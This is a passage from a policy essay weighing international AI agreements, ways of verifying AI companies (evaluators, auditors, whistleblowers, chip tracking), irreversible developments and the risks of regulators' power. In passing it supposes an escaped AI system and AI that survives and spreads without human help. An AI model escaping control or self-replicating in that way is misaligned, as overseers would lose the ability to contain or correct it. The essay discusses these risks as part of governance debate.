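An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls an AI dialogue. They planned another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether they held it.

A channel for reporting incidents can stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack by a rival, but limiting development would require much more trust. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, but it would be hard to persuade China to accept a limit that preserves an American lead. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal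 an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a group of democracies can't manage a danger of this size alone. It proposes a United Nations process to design inspections that would work between rivals, and a body with wider membership that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. That body would seem fairer to countries outside the coalition, but it would probably take longer to decide, which matters if AI capabilities can jump within months.

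Rivals that distrust each other can still agree to inspections. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a model, and inspectors looking for AI chips would want access to military data centres that neither rival wants to open.

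### Four ways to check

METR's evaluators began working with Anthropic in October. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. They could discover that staff had skipped a test or started a training run early, but they could also miss work the company hid from them, and they might become reluctant to criticise people they see every day.

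"Employee-like access" is vague, since employees of the same company can see very different things. It isn't clear which of Anthropic's systems METR's team can open, or what it may publish without the company's consent. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic isn't encouraging, because the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that they have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He's right that voluntary evaluators can't force a company to stop, but they can make it harder for the company to break a promise quietly if they can speak publicly without its permission.

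Outside auditors periodically examine a company's records and controls. They can find missing approvals or faulty monitoring, and they can compare companies because they audit several. They are likely to miss anything that happens between visits or falls outside the agreed scope. A company that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning about $52 million from the company in 2000. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors and charging companies for the work.

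Protecting whistleblowers can bring out facts that the records don't show, such as an order to keep a test result from the evaluators. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only those whose jobs involve managing such risks, though an engineer on another team may know just as much. Employees may also keep quiet because they own shares in the company or believe in its mission. As AI models take over more of the research, fewer people will be in a position to notice that something is wrong.

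Governments could also track AI chips. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make almost all the advanced ones, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres. He suggests that new chips should work only if they can securely confirm their location. Tracking could reveal a large hidden data centre, but it would be much less useful against smuggled chips or older ones without the feature. Inspectors would also need separate equipment to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one, because its location doesn't show this. Nobody has yet made such equipment robust enough to resist a determined government.

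The four methods work better together. If a company secretly trains a model in another building, evaluators at its headquarters may see nothing, but chip records could reveal the building. If it trains the model in its usual data centre but skips the required tests, the chip records will look normal and only someone inside will know.

In the model, a race becomes riskier when companies know more about their rivals' progress, so checking could also add to the danger. Inspectors could reduce this risk by publishing only whether each company had met its limits and giving details of its capabilities to the regulator alone.

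### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. He identifies 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to. He considers four of them reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and the growing political influence of AI companies. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that nobody tracks. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

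- better algorithms
- entirely new ways of building AI
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help

This list includes creating a dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it, because training a model takes far more equipment than running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training produces many copies, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted them all. Once a model has been trained, governments would have to watch small computers as well as large data centres, so Barnett thinks a ban has to take effect before training.

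Better algorithms are on the list because nobody can make researchers forget them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between just over one year and just over four. A treaty with a fixed cap on computing power might therefore remain useful for several years or for hardly any time.

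Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that governments can't contain. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. He wants them to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report on their models' capabilities, and start building trust between the United States and China. These measures would make it possible to stop AI development, but would not stop it on their own.

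Not knowing where the point of no return lies is a good reason to take cheap precautions now, but a weaker reason to take expensive ones, because the same argument would apply every year, whatever the evidence. Barnett says that his measures would cost relatively little. Registering large data centres probably would, but he also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they would have to rent computing power instead. Universities and start-ups would then depend on a few large cloud companies, some of which compete with them in AI.

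### Rules that keep out smaller rivals

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect established companies, because only they can afford to comply. A fixed cost does fall hardest on small companies. If evaluators and tests cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on them, while a company with $20 million would spend half.

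Established companies can also benefit from the content of the rules. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral notes that a company helping to set the safety threshold for a type of model can influence when, or whether, a rival's model passes. For example, it could push for a test that its own model already passes, or for a security standard that no developer of downloadable models could meet.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Amodei wants to reduce the hurdles for companies that aren't at the frontier, according to Lawfare. SB 53 does this with thresholds for computing power and revenue, which resolve the objection for nearly all start-ups. But a new company with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model and escape most of the law. An exemption based on computing power and tested capabilities would be better, because it would cover a developer only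 while its models weren't dangerous. Evaluators would be affordable for any company that can pay for a frontier training run.

Exemptions don't stop large companies from shaping the rules for whoever reaches the frontier next. To prevent this, a public body could write the tests, publish its reasons, and give companies no vote. It could also let small developers use its testing facilities for free. Companies would still need to advise on technical questions, since they know their models best, but they could do so in public.

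### A regulator with too much power

A regulator that can block a model could also misuse that power. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei supports giving the government this power, although his own company's dispute with the Pentagon shows the danger. A government that could license training runs could put much more pressure on a company than the Pentagon did, perhaps to make its chatbot speak more favorably of the president.

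An international regulator could be even harder to remove. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a worldwide halt to frontier development, which they think would keep the risks of war, misuse and loss of control low. But they rate its risk of locking in something harmful, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium. They rate that risk as high for a US government project to build advanced AI first and medium for private development with little regulation, so by their ratings, leaving companies alone wouldn't avoid the danger of concentrated power.

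Legislators can limit a regulator's discretion by listing the dangers that justify blocking a model and defining each with a test. Most of the dangers named in Amodei's proposed law are reasonably specific, but "national security" could cover almost anything a government dislikes. The law could also require written reasons for every decision and forbid the regulator from considering the political slant of a model's answers. Officials would be harder to pressure if they had fixed terms and a president couldn't dismiss them over a single decision.

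Courts are another check, but they are slow. Anthropic waited about half a year for rulings on the Pentagon's designations, and an AI company can lose its place at the frontier in that time. But if the regulator had to win in court before acting, a dangerous model might be in use for months.

A compromise would let the regulator block a model immediately, but for no more than 30 days unless a judge extended the order. The developer would have to show the judge that its safeguards were adequate. A hostile government could still delay a company by a month, and might do so repeatedly, so the law would also need to forbid a second order without new evidence.
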